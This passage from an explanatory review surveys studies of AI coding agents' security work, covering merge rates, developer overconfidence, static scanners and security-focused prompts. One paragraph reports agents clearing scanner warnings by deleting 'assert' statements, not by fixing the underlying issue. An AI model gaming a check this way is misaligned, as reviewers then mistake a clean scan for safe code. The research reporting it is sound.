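The difference in merge rates mostly reflects which agents did the work. Projects usually merge Codex's pull requests, but Codex wrote only about 22% of the security-related ones, compared with 65% of all the agents' pull requests. If every agent's security work had merged at the same rate as its other work, the merge rate for security work would still have been only about 64%. Claude Code had the largest gap between its security work and its other work. Projects merged 58.6% of the former and 73.6% of the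 latter. The mix of agents probably explains some of the difference in waiting time too.

These findings concern changes described as security work. An ordinary feature can introduce an SQL injection vulnerability with no mention of security to alert the reviewer. The studies by Kraishan, Almukhtar and colleagues, and Rabbi and colleagues, along with *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, also draw on the same collection of pull requests, which ends in mid-2025. They are therefore not four independent pieces of evidence, and they provide little evidence about newer agents.

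### Are people too confident in AI-assisted code?

People who trust code too much may review it less carefully. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023), in which 47 participants solved security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. According to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), participants with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Kraishan reports that a user study by Sandoval and colleagues reached partly conflicting conclusions.

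The experiment predates today's coding agents. Its participants used an assistant while writing code themselves, whereas people now often review a finished change that an agent has written and tested. Newer models may write safer code, but people may also trust an agent more readily when it reports passing tests.

Newer studies examine related questions but do not repeat the experiment with current agents. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had 44 professional developers complete tasks using security APIs, with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. The developers knew the researchers would assess security, yet few considered it when using Copilot, and many did not realise their finished code was insecure.

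This supports the concern about overconfidence, but it also shows that code written without AI is not a safe standard for comparison. *From Preventive to Reactive*, a study based on observations of and interviews with 15 professional engineers, found that assistants left out security measures unless people explicitly asked for them. A direct update of Perry's experiment could test whether reading the code corrects misplaced confidence. One group would use a current agent, and everyone would then rate the security of the result before and after reading the diff.

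### Can scanners catch what reviewers miss?

A scanner can check every change for known patterns, however many changes arrive. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) describes an organisation that runs SonarQube on each proposed change before it is merged. If SonarQube detects that a change would introduce a bug or vulnerability, the system rejects the change and tells the developer to fix the problem. The organisation adopted this rule after several months of testing, but the account does not report how many vulnerabilities it prevented.

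The studies of merged pull requests show roughly how often such a rule would block a change. A rule against any new Semgrep finding would have blocked 51 of the 354 merged changes in Rabbi and colleagues' data, or about one in seven. A similar Bandit rule would have blocked 27 of the 322 merged refactoring changes, or about one in twelve. Someone would then have to separate real problems from false alarms. If most were false alarms, developers might start overriding the scanner, much as people click through permission prompts.

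Scanners also miss flaws that depend on what the program is for. If a shop's code lets any logged-in customer open any invoice, a scanner may not flag any line, because it has no information about who should see which invoice. A person who knows the business can catch this if they read the code.

An agent can also clear a scanner's warnings without making the code safer. Almukhtar and colleagues studied a sample of commits that had removed unusually many warnings. To clear warnings about "assert", agents deleted the statement in 16 cases and replaced it with a more dependable check in 4. Deleting it is harmless if the check was unnecessary, but otherwise it removes a protection along with the warning. A reviewer therefore needs to see how the agent resolved a warning, not just that the final scan was clean.

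A reviewer that looks specifically for security faults may do better than a general one. In the experiment described earlier, models asked to look for vulnerabilities in their own code recognised 79% of them, although every sample contained one. Researchers have not yet established how much a dedicated human security review helps with agents' code.

### Does asking for secure code help?

An easier safeguard is to ask the agent for secure code from the start. Andročec (2026) tested this in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, using 100 descriptions of small and medium-sized web applications. Claude Code and Codex each built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. These requirements included keeping user text out of database queries and storing passwords safely. Andročec then scanned all 400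 applications, which nobody had reviewed or corrected.

| Findings | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Serious findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| Serious findings in outside packages | 198 | 344 |

The paragraph reduced the number of findings by 35% after adjustment for application type, and it worked about equally well with both agents. Most of the improvement came from protective settings that the agents otherwise left out.

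The rise in the last row was a side effect of meeting the requirements. The agents roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the applications relied on, and scanners report known weaknesses in those packages. Some of the additions were unnecessary, such as login software in applications that had no users to log in. The number of serious findings per package did not rise, so the agents weren't choosing worse packages on average.

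The number of serious findings varied with the choice of package. Among the Node.js applications that needed certain security and storage functions, 67 used at least one of three packages that bring in many others when installed. Those applications averaged 5.1 serious findings. Another 12 used only simpler alternatives and had none. Andročec didn't assign the packages at random, but the contrast suggests that a team could avoid much of the problem by naming approved packages in its instructions. A reviewer who read only the application's own code would not see any of these findings.

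Security instructions may help less when an agent changes existing software, where earlier developers have chosen most of the settings. Andročec cites SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests in real projects, on which only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure. Hints about possible vulnerabilities did not solve the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that on another test, the best combination of agent and model produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of 105 tasks. Those tasks are much harder than typical work because they came from places where real projects had once introduced a vulnerability. Andročec concludes that security instructions should not replace review when an agent edits an existing program.
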